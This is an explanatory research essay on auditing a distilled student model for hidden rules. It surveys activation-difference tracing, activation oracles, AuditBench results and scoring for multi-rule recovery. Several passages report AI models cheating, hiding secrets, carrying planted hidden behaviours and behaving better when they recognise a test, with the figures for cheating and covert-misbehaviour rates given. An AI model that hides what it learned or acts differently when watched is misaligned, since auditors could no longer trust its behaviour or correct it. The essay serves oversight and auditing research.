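For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first column required only recognizing that the model had learned about cakes, while the second required specific facts such as the oven temperature. For the shop's student, the first column would require only "customer service for household goods", which the auditor already knows. The second would require details such as the 10% limit in rule 2.

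Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by moving toward cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the student's activity along δ with the starting model's. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them.

If that explanation is right, δ mostly reveals what the training examples had in common, so it would probably miss rule 4, as SAR's direction would. Adding unrelated text to the training data also weakens the trace. One unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts, no agent's average score was higher than the score for naming the subject. Half the data for AuditBench's transcript-trained models was ordinary conversation, which may be one reason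 tools that read internal activity barely helped with those models.

The auditor may not need the exact starting model. In five tests with false facts, Minder and colleagues instead compared the student with the base model from before its chatbot training, and the agent did about as well. The effects of the narrow training still stood out among the changes from chatbot training. Broad chatbot training left little or no readable trace by itself, so this method suits a small developer's narrowly trained student much better than a model trained on a constitution covering many subjects.

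### Asking another model to read the activity

A list of words leaves the auditor to guess how they fit together. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it. It differs from an introspection adapter, which makes the student itself report what it learned. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by training an adapter on a copy of the starting model. It works in three steps:

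1. The auditor runs the student on a message and saves its internal activity v at one or more tokens.
2. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each saved vector. At an early layer, the placeholder's own activity h becomes h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖, so the saved vector has the same size as h whatever its original size.
3. The auditor adds a question in plain English, and the oracle answers it.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or guess the words before or after the saved activity. In others, it had to answer questions about the instructions in a model's system prompt, such as the tone they required. This last task is close to what the shop's auditor wants, but the oracle was trained on models that still had their instructions. Distillation makes a student's outputs resemble the teacher's, but the student could produce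 them through different internal activity.

Karvonen and colleagues found that some of the oracle's skill carries over to fine-tuned models. Cywiński and colleagues had trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. On models that followed an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

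Another test used models trained on biographies of 100 invented people. Each model was given only a person's name, and the oracle was asked about that person's favorite food, sport and so on. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. An oracle is a poor substitute for asking the model directly when the model can and will answer. It makes more sense for rules that a student model follows but can't describe.

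Simple methods also worked well on models that kept secrets, and Cywiński and colleagues found that the most effective techniques needed no access to internal activity. One was to have the model continue a reply that began with words such as "My secret is:". The shop's auditor could begin a reply with "I always pass the customer to a human when" and compare how the student and the starting model complete it. However, a wrong ending would not be surprising, because of the reversal curse.

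An oracle may give a correct answer only because it has reconstructed the text that the model was reading, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains. For example, if the auditor's message mentions a solicitor, an oracle that reports something about legal threats may only have recovered the message. The auditor should use messages that don't mention the subject and disregard any answer that the oracle also gives for the starting model. They could also give the oracle the difference in activity between the trained model and the starting model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models trained on bad advice, and an agent using the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the advice but little more.

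Oracles also guess when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, and it often states these guesses confidently.

In AuditBench, the five tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and edited replies. They made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts and edited replies, and they lowered the rate by more than three percentage points on both groups trained with KTO. One document-trained model's hidden behavior was skepticism about AI regulation. Investigations using ordinary chat found it in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 using the sparse autoencoder, 14 using the oracle, and 15 using each of two black-box tools with helpers.

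### When the model recognizes a test

An auditor who tests behavior assumes that the student responds to them as it would to a customer. A student with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, may behave better during tests, leading the auditor to infer rules that it doesn't follow at other times.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds in its abstract that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In earlier tests, two Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

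Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that these figures don't show whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

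Experiments that change the model's belief about whether it is being tested are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

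*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* summarizes an older experiment that edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

These studies concern misbehavior that a model might have reason to hide. A shop assistant has less reason to change its refund limit when it suspects a test, and a student built on a small, older model may never suspect one. But seven refund requests that close in on £50 don't look like ordinary customer messages. The auditor can make the test less obvious by taking real messages from the logs and changing one detail in each. They can also send the same messages with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the student's decisions change, the auditor shouldn't rely on its answers to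 obvious test messages. If they don't, the student may have recognized the test both times.

An auditor with access to the student's internals could also suppress the activity associated with being tested and see whether the student still approves the same refunds. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need such access because a model may recognize a test without saying so, and gives the example of steering a model's internal activity during alignment tests.

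### Recovering several rules at once

An AuditBench agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses matches one behavior. If the other nine are wrong, its hallucination rate is 0.9, and Gressel and colleagues would score it 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, before any penalty for length. An agent that found two of the shop's five rules and made eight wrong guesses would have a coverage of 0.4 and a hallucination rate of 0.8, for a score of 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08. Some of the guesses counted as wrong might be true of the student, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that their agents can find odd habits the starting model already had.

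Finding every rule is also much less likely than finding one. If an agent had an independent 35.5% chance of finding each of the five rules, it would find 1.8 on average but would find all five in only about one of every 180 investigations (0.355⁵ ≈ 0.6%).

Repeating the investigation helps more with some rules than others. Over 16 runs, an agent would almost certainly find a rule that it has a 35.5% chance of finding in each run. For a rule with a 1 in 16 chance per run, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or about 64%. The 16 runs would produce 160 guesses, which the auditor would have to merge and then test against both the student and the starting model. The tool-to-agent gap suggests that testing is the easier part, so repeating the investigation may be worth the effort.

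Rules that interact cause a different problem. When a model has one planted behavior, an agent that notices something odd can usually connect it to that behavior. But the shop's student might give a short reply recommending an own-brand kettle because of rule 2, rule 5 or both. To separate them, the auditor has to change the price and the safety risk independently. With 30 rules, there would be 435 pairs to check this way.

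Two experiments come near to testing a whole rulebook. Shenoy and colleagues studied a model with 52 behaviors, the closer of the two in number of rules, but those behaviors all served one aim. The method Hu and colleagues used is closer to such a test. They had a language model read a recovered prompt and make five predictions about how the fine-tuned model would behave, and repeated this ten times. A recovered prompt can have a dozen sentences, enough for several rules, but the scoring covered a single trait, such as flattery or an evil persona, and didn't require exact quantities.

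A direct test would start with a rulebook of perhaps 30 rules that apply at different rates, including some that conflict. Researchers would distill it into a student model using ordinary conversations, then measure which rules the student had learned. Next, an investigator that had never seen the rulebook would submit one list of the rules it inferred, with their limits, exceptions and priorities. The researchers could score that list separately against the written rules and the learned ones, counting invented rules as well as correct ones. If they also recorded how often each rule applied in the training conversations, they could measure how rare a rule has to be before investigators stop finding it.
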